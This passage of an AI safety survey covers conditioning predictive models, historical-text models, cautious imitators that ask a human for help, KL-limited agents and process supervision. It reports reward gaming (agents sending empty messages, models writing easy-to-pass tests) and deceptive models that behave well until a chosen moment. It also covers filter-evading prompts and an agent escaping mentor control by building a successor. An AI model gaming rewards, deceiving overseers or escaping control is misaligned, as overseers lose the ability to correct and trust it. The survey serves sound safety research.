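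Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to using only truthful tags in training. They think users could still put false tags in their prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict its training data rather than any text that resembles it. Keeping the training tags truthful is hard even when nobody intends to deceive. A library may record a journal under the year of its first issue, so that a volume from the 1960s is dated before the First World War.

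### Prompts taken from real logs

A developer could use only tasks that people have really brought to the model, rather than inventing prompts. Safety testers have moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that invented tests may cover too few of the uses in which a new model could misbehave, and that simulating real use is a better way to find misbehaviour and estimate how often it occurs.

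*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each test with a recorded session of an AI agent doing real work, then adds an invented continuation. To check that the continuation does not make the session less realistic, the researchers compare both parts with 30 other real sessions. Ten of these contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not identify a session as a test. The researchers look mainly at whether the continuation seems less real than the original session, since some real sessions already look odd.

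A conversation with a real opening can still show signs of being artificial. Li and colleagues tested a method in which a developer takes a real conversation, deletes the end and has a new model write a replacement. Even when they replaced up to nine messages, how test-like the conversation seemed still depended on which model had written the original, possibly because that model's style remained in the messages they kept.

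For imitators, a more basic problem with logs is that an AI wrote most of a recorded session with a coding agent. The session is real, but an imitator that continues it faithfully will imitate an AI. Only logs of people working with people, such as letters between doctors or programmers' comments on each other's code, would provide human precedent. Logs also contain only the tasks that people already bring, which rules out prompts C and D completely and prompt B almost completely.

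How a prompt is chosen from real logs also matters, because only a random draw avoids selecting for particular traits. Searching a million real tasks for the one whose author seems most brilliant applies about 20 bits of selection, roughly as much as inventing a prompt with a probability of 1 in a million.

### Removing AI-written text

Restrictions on prompts would matter less if the model never predicted an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text from the training data while keeping human writing about AI. The model would learn that AI systems exist but that their output never appears in the data. It might then predict a human author even for a prompt containing very good text.

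They give three reasons for doubt:

- If any AI text slips through, "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data, and the model is unlikely to learn it.
- Developers don't know how to control what a model concludes about the way they collected its data.
- A malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter as human.

Hubinger's group regard the last of these as perhaps fatal. It is fatal if the model assigns a high probability to such an AI. But getting people to write a document is harder for an AI than writing it itself, so clean data might still make the model give somewhat less weight to the hidden-AI explanation.

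### Models trained only on old text

Text from before a chosen date doesn't need to be checked with an AI-writing detector, provided the dates are right. Several groups have trained models on such text since 2025, mostly to study history or to test whether a model can anticipate later discoveries.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small prototype that took 90 hours and about $1,440 of computing to train. It reproduced the style of its period much better than a modern model did, but its writing was less coherent. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was built mostly from digitised books in Harvard's library. Talkie is the largest of these models whose size is known, and was trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*,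 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a family of pre-1918 Polish models, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese one.

The table compares four historical models with two ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues measured their scores on the easier half of a multiple-choice grade-school science test, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters | Training text | Science test |
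|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1880–1914 | 0.8 billion | 26.5 billion tokens | Not tested |
| Ranke-4B | Up to 1913–1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Not tested |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL (ordinary) | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B (ordinary) | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | | 77% |

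Talkie scored slightly better than GPT-2 XL but has about eight times as many parameters. Levine's group also compared it with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Talkie performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic but did worse on knowledge questions, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. When shown some examples of Python, a programming language that appeared some sixty years after Talkie's training data ends, it could write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. In one case it turned code for encrypting a message into code for decrypting it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

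Part of the weakness comes from scanning errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on machine-read pages learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that well over a trillion tokens of old English text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

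These models also provide the best evidence on whether developers can keep unwanted text out. Talkie's developers filtered their data for anachronistic phrases, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into the model. TypewriterLM's developers applied strict filters and still found leaks from mislabelled serials, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Leaks were rare overall. None of the historical models that Luo's group tested could describe and date more than 0.1% of events from after its cutoff. But TypewriterLM could do so for only 6% of events from before its cutoff, so its low score on later events is partly due to poor recall of events in general. Removing AI-written text from recent data would be harder, because AI text has no equivalent of the date usually printed in old books.

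Turning such a model into a useful assistant can reintroduce the influence of modern AI. Levine's group used one Claude model to score talkie's answers during training and another to hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version wrote in numbered lists after this process. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from old documents, apart from a short list of function words. This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but Claude still wrote the first thousand questions. An imitator needs none of this training, because the untuned model already continues documents.

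The historical models also suggest that probability can detect unfamiliar content on average. Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable each was under the model. Average improbability rose after 1930, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo's group saw a similar rise after the cutoffs of the models they tested, while an ordinary modern model's results stayed fairly flat. Probability can therefore show that a decade is beyond the training data, but it barely distinguishes one distant decade from another. These results are also averages over many descriptions, whereas a filter has to judge each prompt individually.

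Historical models used as imitators would give very little weight to an AI author. The weight might not be zero, since the play that introduced the word "robot" dates from 1920 and ends in a robot uprising. But these models are no use for questions about modern AI. Asked about 2026, talkie described a Europe of a billion people and steamships that cross the Atlantic in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A model with a cutoff shortly before chatbots became common would be more useful, because its training data could include early research on AI alignment but very little text by AI. Finance researchers have trained families of models with a new cutoff for each year from about 2000 to 2024, to keep forecasting models from training on data from the period they predict. The largest have 4 billion parameters, so they are far too small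 for research.

### Not knowing which condition a prompt imposes

All of these checks assume that a prompt's text reveals what the user is asking for. Critics of conditioning proposals doubt that people can usually tell this from the text. A prompt that describes a careful statistician might lead the model to imitate one, a textbook example of one, or a chatbot playing the part. The user can't tell which by reading the prompt, and the answers may look much the same. Tags would help, because a user could query the model for the date and source it has inferred, but they don't identify the author.

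The critics also have a point about how people choose prompts. Prompting is supposed to have an advantage over reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce whatever earns a high score, because a person can understand a prompt and judge its safety beforehand. In practice, people often try many prompts and keep whichever gives the best results. They are then selecting by results, as reinforcement learning does, and they understand the chosen prompt no better than they would understand a trained model. The prompt may work because it leads the imitator to write like a more careful person, or because it leads it to write like an AI.

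Repeated attempts also make an artificial prompt more likely to pass the checks. If a filter wrongly passes 1 artificial prompt in 10, and its errors are independent, a user who tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The attackers who lowered their strings' perplexity and the testers who revised their messages with the tested model's help both searched in this way, and both got more past the judge.

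Supporters of conditioning largely accept that the criticism applies to today's models. They reply that reinforcement learning will also become riskier as models improve, and that people will need to understand what a powerful predictor infers from its input, however it is used. This is a reason to study prompts, but it does not show that anyone can yet tell what condition a prompt sets.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a more disciplined search. Users list conditions from most to least probable, measure the results as they go down the list, and stop when the results no longer improve. This avoids taking on more risk in pursuit of ability that the model doesn't have. Users still select by results, but writing the list in advance limits how much. A user who commits to eight conditions, each checked for precedent, can apply at most 3 bits of selection by choosing among them, in addition to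 the improbability of the chosen condition.

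## Imitators that stop and ask when they lack precedent

These checks happen before the model writes anything, and they depend on someone noticing that a prompt is unrealistic. An imitator could instead check for precedent as it works and hand over to a person when it finds none. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the 2022 paper whose theorem supports the safety argument for imitators.

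The imitator is meant to learn on the job in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed that learning happens in separate rounds, with a fresh start each time, but a sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship.

### Acting only where the models agree

The imitator starts with a large collection of models of the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. Each model gives probabilities for what the demonstrator would do in any situation. It also has a weight, which rises or falls according to how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actual choices. At each step, the imitator follows this procedure:

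1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose the action, and update the weights with the answer.

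Suppose three models have weights of 70%, 29% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The imitator drops the third because its share of the combined weight is below α. The other two disagree about actions a and b.

| | Action a | Action b | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Final outcome if the first model is right | 0.87 | 0.13 | |

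The last row adds the times when the demonstrator answers a question by choosing that action. An ordinary predictor would average the two models by weight and choose b about 19% of the time, while the real person chooses it only 10% of the time.

The imitator uses disagreement between its models to detect a lack of precedent. If people have often been in similar circumstances, it has already used the record of their behaviour to eliminate models that predict them badly, so the remaining models agree. But if nobody has, models that fit the record equally well can still make different predictions. The imitator also doesn't ask about novelty that makes no difference to behaviour. When a doctor meets a new disease, the models may all predict that the doctor will isolate the patient but disagree about the drug, and the imitator would ask only about the drug. Nobody has to solve the reference class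 problem by listing the features that make two cases alike, although the choice of models and their starting weights partly determines which cases count as alike.

Cohen and Hutter tried the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice had four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client left if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked roughly 487 questions per run. About 12,000 steps in each run involved a client's request, so the imitator asked a question on about 4% of those steps, and no client left in any run.

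At step 1,000 of one run, a certain combination of features had a true probability of 22% for the second client. The imitator cautiously gave it 11%, because one of the models it still kept did.

### Limits on questions and disasters

The theorems assume that one of the imitator's models is exactly right about the demonstrator and that the fraction α is smaller than that model's starting weight, w. The results about events also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

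The imitator then keeps the true model at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the chance that it ever drops the true model is at most 1%.

Questions also become rarer. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and n the number of possible actions. Cohen and Hutter proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

n × (24/w + 12) / α³.

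Since the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, but the imitator may never stop asking questions. For example, if θ fell as 1 divided by the square root of the step number, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, its choices become more and more like the demonstrator's. And if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

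The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the true model does, and asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. So an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator, or 1.3 times in the worked example. These factors multiply over successive steps, so ten steps at 1.3 could make a disastrous sequence about 14 times as likely. As the questions become rarer, the factors approach 1. An action that the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero.

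The numerical limits are extremely loose. If the travel agent's half-million models start with equal weights, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Asking at every step of the run would give a sum of 32,768, so the theorem doesn't rule that out. With the same settings, the limit on bad events is useful for a single step only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event has more than ten million billion zeros after the decimal point. The theorems establish that questions become rarer and that impossible events stay impossible, but the evidence that the number of questions can be practical comes from the simulation. Cohen and Hutter call the dependence on w a weakness and are not sure whether a better proof could improve it.

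They also concede that the first assumption is often unrealistic because no computer model of a person will be exactly right. They hope a close approximation would be enough but have not proved it.

### Models that wait for their moment

The method handles the hidden-AI explanation differently from the limits on prompts. One of the imitator's models might predict the demonstrator perfectly until a well-chosen moment and then predict something harmful. In the earlier odds calculation, such a model took over the output once its weight was high enough. Here it can't cause an action alone, whatever its weight, because the imitator takes an action only to the extent that all the kept models predict it. As long as the true model is one of them, a high weight on the hidden-AI model makes the imitator ask more questions but doesn't make it less safe.

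The imitator could need to ask a great many questions. Cohen announced the paper in a 2021 online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where one commenter imagined a large set of wrong models that each make their errors at different steps. Earlier questions can't expose them all, so the imitator has to keep asking, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

Cohen agreed but thought the case unrealistic at the start of learning. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so each question would eliminate a large share of them. The number of questions would then depend mainly on the deceptive models' weight relative to the true one's. The commenter replied that if models are a trillion bits long, a deceptive model could easily be 100 bits shorter than an honest one. Each bit saved doubles a model's weight, so this could require about 10³⁰ questions.

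Cohen expected deceptive models to be longer, because they have to work out what the demonstrator would do and also when to stop doing it. The commenter correctly pointed out that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Cohen's argument therefore doesn't prove that deceptive models are longer, and nobody has measured the difference in length for real systems.

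Another commenter sketched a rule that asks less often. It assumes that the malign models have a combined weight of at most ε and that the true model has a weight of at least δ. If there are only two possible answers, the imitator gives one without asking when the models supporting it outweigh the others by more than ε, because malign models could not have changed which answer had more weight. It also answers when all the models agree, and otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, that is about 110 questions.

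This works for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. For one who acts partly at random, the first commenter expected the number of questions to grow as the square of ε/δ, to about 10,000 in this example. The commenter also thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the rule would not help.

Other readers disagreed about whether the paper addressed a real problem. One objected that it assumed a perfect Bayesian learner, which updates its weights exactly as probability theory requires. The reader withdrew the objection after learning that the assumption applied to the training process and not the trained model, but still thought most of the danger lies in how real training differs from the ideal.

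### An agent that exploits the imitator's doubt

Developers of leading chatbots train a predictive model further with reinforcement learning and penalise it for straying too far from the original. The penalty is meant to let the system pursue the reward without doing anything the people it imitates wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this safeguard can fail in new situations.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an agent strays from the original model. It is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is than the original model to take each action. A budget of 10 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) lets an agent always do something that the original model would do about once in 22,000 tries, and 20 nats allows something it would do about once in 485 million. The budget plays a similar role to a quantilizer's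 q.

Developers measure the agent's divergence from an imitator of a person. If the person would never take some action but the imitator has no evidence of this, it may give the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The agent can then take the action every time with a divergence of about 7 nats, whereas its divergence from the real person would be infinite.

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent can switch to pursuing reward after a new event while staying close to an ideal Bayesian imitator, even if no demonstrator would ever have behaved that way. The imitator considers every possible program and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that models the demonstrator, another program behaves identically until some specified new event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the reward takes 30 extra bits, the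 second program has about a billionth of the first's weight. Data from before the event can't change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. So when the event comes, the agent can pursue the reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event not yet in it takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

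The researchers looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023 trained only to predict text. An agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the ordinary Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, and four had 10 nats. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

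The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5. Empty messages also leave room for many more scored replies. The agents used much of their budget on the first few, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat agents in 89% of cases and better than the 10-nat agents in 85%. It rated the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82%.

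Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the total budget left the share of empty messages about the same for the 10-nat agents and increased it for the 20-nat ones. An average KL limit can therefore hide a large total departure, just as a prompt's average bits per token can.

The experiment tests only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. But talking to a student is not a new situation, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. The silence was also simple in itself, whereas in the proof the behaviour is simple because "earn the most reward" is a short instruction.

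### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator instead of the ordinary one. Suppose two surviving models have equal weights, and one gives an odd action a probability of 1% while the other gives it zero. An ordinary imitator averages these to 0.5%, so an agent can take the action whenever its limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least 5.3 nats. The cautious imitator uses the lower figure, zero, so no finite limit allows the action.

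"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that, as long as the cautious imitator keeps the true model among those it considers, any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the real demonstrator. The paper describes this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent then avoids an action unless it has enough evidence that the person might take it. When the rule leaves it no acceptable action, it has to stop, and preferably ask.

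They have not tested this, because no one knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a language model. Training several models and checking whether they agree might be a start, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which imitators that asked for help in this way were more robust. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Where disaster is possible, Cohen and colleagues would not endorse the method without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

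### Other tests for new situations

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later design that uses pessimism to decide when to hand over control. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world includes a terrible reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

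Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history so far and stops exactly at that moment. The shorter the program, the newer the moment. "Stop at the first email to the White House" is a short program, so the moment of that email is very new. This measure gives a different answer to the reference class problem because it uses every short description of a situation instead of choosing one. A moment is new if any of those descriptions applies for the first time.

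They proved that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the number of bits needed to describe the event and C is a constant. Extending this guarantee to events that take one more bit to describe requires doubling L, which also doubles their limit on how many times the agent is expected to hand over to a mentor for safety. The theorem covers beneficial events as well as harmful ones, because the agent can't tell them apart in advance. A mentor can only regain control of the agent itself, so the agent might escape the arrangement by building a successor that doesn't hand over to a mentor.

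Another approach judges how familiar a situation is by its distance from earlier ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that a mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Even so, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour also follows a pattern that ordinary learning methods could pick up, their method makes both the rate of asking and the added chance of catastrophe fall towards zero. The method avoids weighing every possible model, but it needs a measure of distance between situations, and choosing that measure again means choosing which features count.

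*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. Its upper limit on the reward an agent loses compared with the mentor grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is 100,000 with two dimensions and about 930,000 with 100 dimensions, so the guarantee would mean little for anything as complicated as a conversation.

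### What asking costs

The first obstacle is computation. Cohen and Hutter's imitator is computable if its models are limited to fast programs, but there are far too many such programs to run. The agent with a −L reward isn't computable at all. Any real system would have to approximate these designs, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that an approximation that is good on average may not be good enough.

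A network's errors can concentrate in rare situations. Suppose a kind of task makes up 1 in 1,000 of the training examples, and the agent's own choices lead to some set of circumstances 50 times as often as in training. The limit on the error there is about 50,000 times the average training error, and Suwandi proved that errors of this order do occur for some tasks. A network could therefore be confidently wrong, and not ask, in the unusual situations where asking matters. Suwandi worked out how cautious the handover threshold must be for the approximate agent to make every handover the ideal agent would. But one of Suwandi's counterexamples shows that matching the ideal agent's handovers does not always prevent the forbidden event.

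A demonstrator also has to be available, and most of the questions come early. Recording the demonstrator for a long time before the imitator acts would eliminate many models, but that also takes the demonstrator's time. The burden also depends on the imitator's speed. At the travel agent's average rate of 4%, a model issuing 1,000 commands an hour to a chemical plant would ask 40 questions an hour, and the plant may not be able to wait for the answers. A commenter on Cohen's post raised the possibility that many systems would stop at the same moment. Copies of one imitator serving ten million users would be uncertain in the same situations, so a single unfamiliar event could make them all question the same few people.

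Asking works best for prompts like A, the statistician's review, because a statistician can answer the questions. The research team in prompt B would have to do the research to answer a question about its eventual findings. There is nobody to ask about the article from 2050 or the superhuman report.

The theorems compare the imitator with the demonstrator, not with the right answer. If the demonstrator panics in an unfamiliar emergency, an accurate imitator will learn to panic too. Still, the person who answers is in the actual situation, and a prompt reviewer can't put anyone there. Each answer also adds to the missing precedent. Once enough doctors have treated the new disease, the models will agree about the drug and the imitator will stop asking.

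## Emulating human reasoning step by step

The cautious imitator asks for help when its models disagree about what a person would do, but it doesn't examine how the models reach their predictions. A model could predict every sentence of a statistician's review by a method no statistician uses, and its answers would show this only in a case where the two methods give different results. Some safety researchers therefore want the reasoning itself to have human precedent, with the system required to work through a problem in steps a person could take and other people could follow.

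### Conjecture's proposal

The best-known plan of this kind is cognitive emulation, proposed by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as building systems whose limits people can predict, before any fully aligned AI exists. For example, the company wanted a program that is good at chess for the same reasons people are.

Conjecture proposed building a system that emulates human thinking and that people can understand by inspecting it. The system could use neural networks, ordinary code or both, as long as its outputs followed the logic of human thought and nothing unexplained went on in the background. An older idea is to simulate a particular person's brain, neuron by neuron. Nobody could read the resulting simulation, so trusting it would mean trusting the copying process.

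Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody knows why. This includes most machine learning and much of human intuition. The company expected to need some Magic, but planned to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it was used. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark any code that gives up the language's memory guarantees as "unsafe", so that reviewers know where to look.

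The safety argument resembles the one for imitators. Conjecture relies on long experience of the conditions in which people behave acceptably. It does not think that people are inherently aligned, or that human thinking would stay safe in very strange conditions. Laws and institutions also assume human limits. The company therefore proposed a test: replacing the people in any scheme that relies on them with emulations should not greatly change how the scheme behaves.

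This test covers mistakes as well as successes. A hospital pharmacist knows that tired doctors confuse drugs with similar names, and checks prescriptions for that mistake. A system that made fewer mistakes than a doctor could still get more of them past the pharmacist if it made them where no doctor would.

People can work hard at almost any goal, as speedrunners do when they compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Conjecture expected emulations to have this flexibility, and thought that developers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires. This part of the plan departs from human precedent, because nobody has ever met a person who had the flexibility without the desires. All the evidence of how people behave when given a task comes from people who also wanted other things.

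### From proposal to product

Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave design rules. Developers would build libraries of human-level procedures, supported by small specialised models, instead of training ever larger general ones. They would keep a person in the loop and avoid autonomous agents. They would not train a system end to end on its results, because nobody would understand the goals this produced. The system would show its work in readable language, and a user could correct a faulty step. Conjecture accepted that such a system would be less powerful than superintelligence and expected the remaining danger to come mainly from misuse.

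At the end of 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) made cognitive emulation the last of five phases. The first was Tactics, a platform for writing and running short AI programs. The second was CTAC, a programming language partway between ordinary code and prompting, which Leahy and Alfour called an early proof of concept. The third was combining many small programs without losing track of them.

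The fourth phase was to teach a model chosen facts while checking what it concluded from each. Ideally, developers would start with an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. Leahy and Alfour found this too expensive and worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. On the fifth phase, they reported a fair amount of progress but put off explaining what human cognition is or how to reproduce it.

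The 2023 proposal was about how a system thinks, but the 2024 tools mostly made it easier to read the program around a language model. One of the roadmap's examples is a single, easily read line of code that prompts a model for a random fluffy mammal, but nobody can read how the model picks the animal. The tools show where the Magic is, as the proposal called for, but they don't reduce it.

A system made of readable parts can also become unmanageable. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small programs, or skills, and reusing them in later ones. Everything Voyager learns is therefore code that a person can check. Its first skills were sensible, such as crafting a chest, but it later added one for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour regarded keeping such a library in order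 as the main problem of the third phase.

Conjecture seems never to have released a system it presented as a finished cognitive emulation, or to have published a trial of its replacement test. Conjecture's *Tactics*, an undated web page, calls Tactics the foundation of cognitive emulation and asks for new partners. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was ending, and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

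### Supervising steps instead of results

A less demanding approach checks the steps the model writes down and leaves its internals alone. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). An outcome-based system learns from its final results, while a process-based system breaks a task into parts that people understand and has people supervise each one.

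They gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. For long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, good results take years to recognise, so there are few outcomes to train on. And a system that learns only from a measured result may find ways to raise the measurement without doing the task. They also feared that outcome-based systems would be hard to abandon once an industry had built on them.

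Later experiments support part of this. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school mathematics. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as feedback on reasoning steps, but models needed feedback on steps, or a learned substitute for it, to reason correctly as well. The best methods cut the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

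In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers went further by collecting 800,000 human judgments of single steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems and using them to train a second model to score steps. When this scorer chose among as many as 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. The choice of a scorer trained on final answers was correct 72.4% of the time. Step-by-step supervision therefore helped here, but mathematics is a favourable case because a step is usually right or wrong regardless of what follows. Choosing one attempt in 1,860 also applies about 11 bits of selection, which carries all the risks of sampling many answers and keeping the best.

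MONA, a 2025 DeepMind method, stops a model from learning to game its reward over several steps. The model learns from the immediate effect of each action and from an overseer's opinion of where the action is likely to lead, but never from what happens later. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA did not, because the reward for the tests did not depend on how easily the program later passed them. This protection depends on the overseer's judgment, and training still favours steps that look good to the overseer.

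### Does a chain of human steps make a safe whole?

The inference from humanlike steps to a safe whole is valid if "humanlike" has a strict meaning. The probability of a line of reasoning is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it:

P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

If a system takes each reasoning step exactly as often as a certain person would at that point, it also reaches every conclusion exactly as often as that person, including catastrophic ones. But small errors compound over many steps. If the system is just 1% more likely than the person to take each step of a 1,000-step plan, it is about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole plan.

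The inference fails if "humanlike" only means that a person could take the step. Suppose reviewers approve any step that a person would take at least 1 time in 20. A person may follow a particular path of 20 such steps only once in 10²⁶ attempts, but a system that chooses among approved steps to reach some goal can follow it every time. Similarly, a club player could have chosen any single move in a strong chess engine's game, but the whole sequence would beat every person alive.

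Much therefore depends on how the steps are selected. Conjecture's rule against end-to-end training addresses this directly, because such training strengthens whichever sequences of steps lead to the result. Process supervision addresses it only if results never affect which approved steps the model prefers.

A language model produces each token of its reasoning in one forward pass, a single run through the network. Hubinger and colleagues agree that writing out the reasoning lets a model solve problems too hard for a single pass, at the very least because it gets more computation. But they argue that trusting the reasoning means believing that the model is predicting one or more trustworthy reasoners, which requires knowing which reasoner it predicts at each pass. A chain might begin as the model's guess at what a careful statistician would write and, after an unusually brilliant step, continue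 as its guess at what a hidden AI would write.

Even a faithful copy of human reasoning is only as safe as the system it is part of. Conjecture claimed that societies have a lot of experience in building safe and beneficial systems out of people. Wei Dai objected that the lack of such knowledge is a major cause of the present danger. Ordinary people run the companies that are racing to build powerful AI, including some founded for safety. Another reader replied that, unlike in Victorian times, food companies no longer knowingly put poison in food and medicine does more good than harm. The reply is fair, but those improvements took generations, with failures small enough for society to survive and learn from, and emulations would not have that history.

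### Long chains and parallel runs

A user who wants a year of research could ask for it one month at a time, pasting each answer into the next prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this kind of chain because the pasted history becomes less probable with every round.

Suppose each round adds one bit of improbability and the model initially assigns a 1 in a million chance to a hidden AI, as in the earlier odds calculation.

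| Way of asking | Improbability of the prompt | Chance that a hidden AI is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 bit | 0.0002% |
| Chain of 13 rounds | 13 bits | 0.8% |
| Chain of 20 rounds | 20 bits | 51% |
| 13 separate prompts | 1 bit each | 0.0026% for all of them together |

The user can make the chain's pace look normal by dating each answer a month after the last, but later answers are then set further in the future, when someone might have built a malign AI.

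Parallel runs keep each prompt probable, but their risks add up. If each run has an independent chance p of producing a bad sample, the chance of at least one bad sample in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad sample reaches 50% after about 6,900 runs and 63% after 10,000. The harm a bad sample does depends on how it is used. A person comparing many answers may notice an odd one, but if a program acts on each answer automatically, one bad answer is enough to cause harm.

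Parallel runs also can't replace a chain when later work depends on earlier work. Twelve research teams working for a month usually won't get as far as one team working for a year.

Wei Dai's variant, which resembles the repeated day that a reader suggested to Wentworth, is a compromise between the two. The imitated researcher starts afresh each day with notes, and so never lives through years of confinement. People can also read the notes each evening and step in if needed.

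As the notes grow, they become less probable and also too long to read. At two pages per working day, they reach about 500 pages after a year, roughly the size of a file that a new employee might inherit. After 20 years they reach 10,000 pages, which nobody can read in a morning. Someone, presumably the imitated researcher, has to condense them, and each summary shapes all the later work. If a mistaken idea sounds convincing in a summary, nobody in the chain remembers the evidence against it.

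### Speed and numbers

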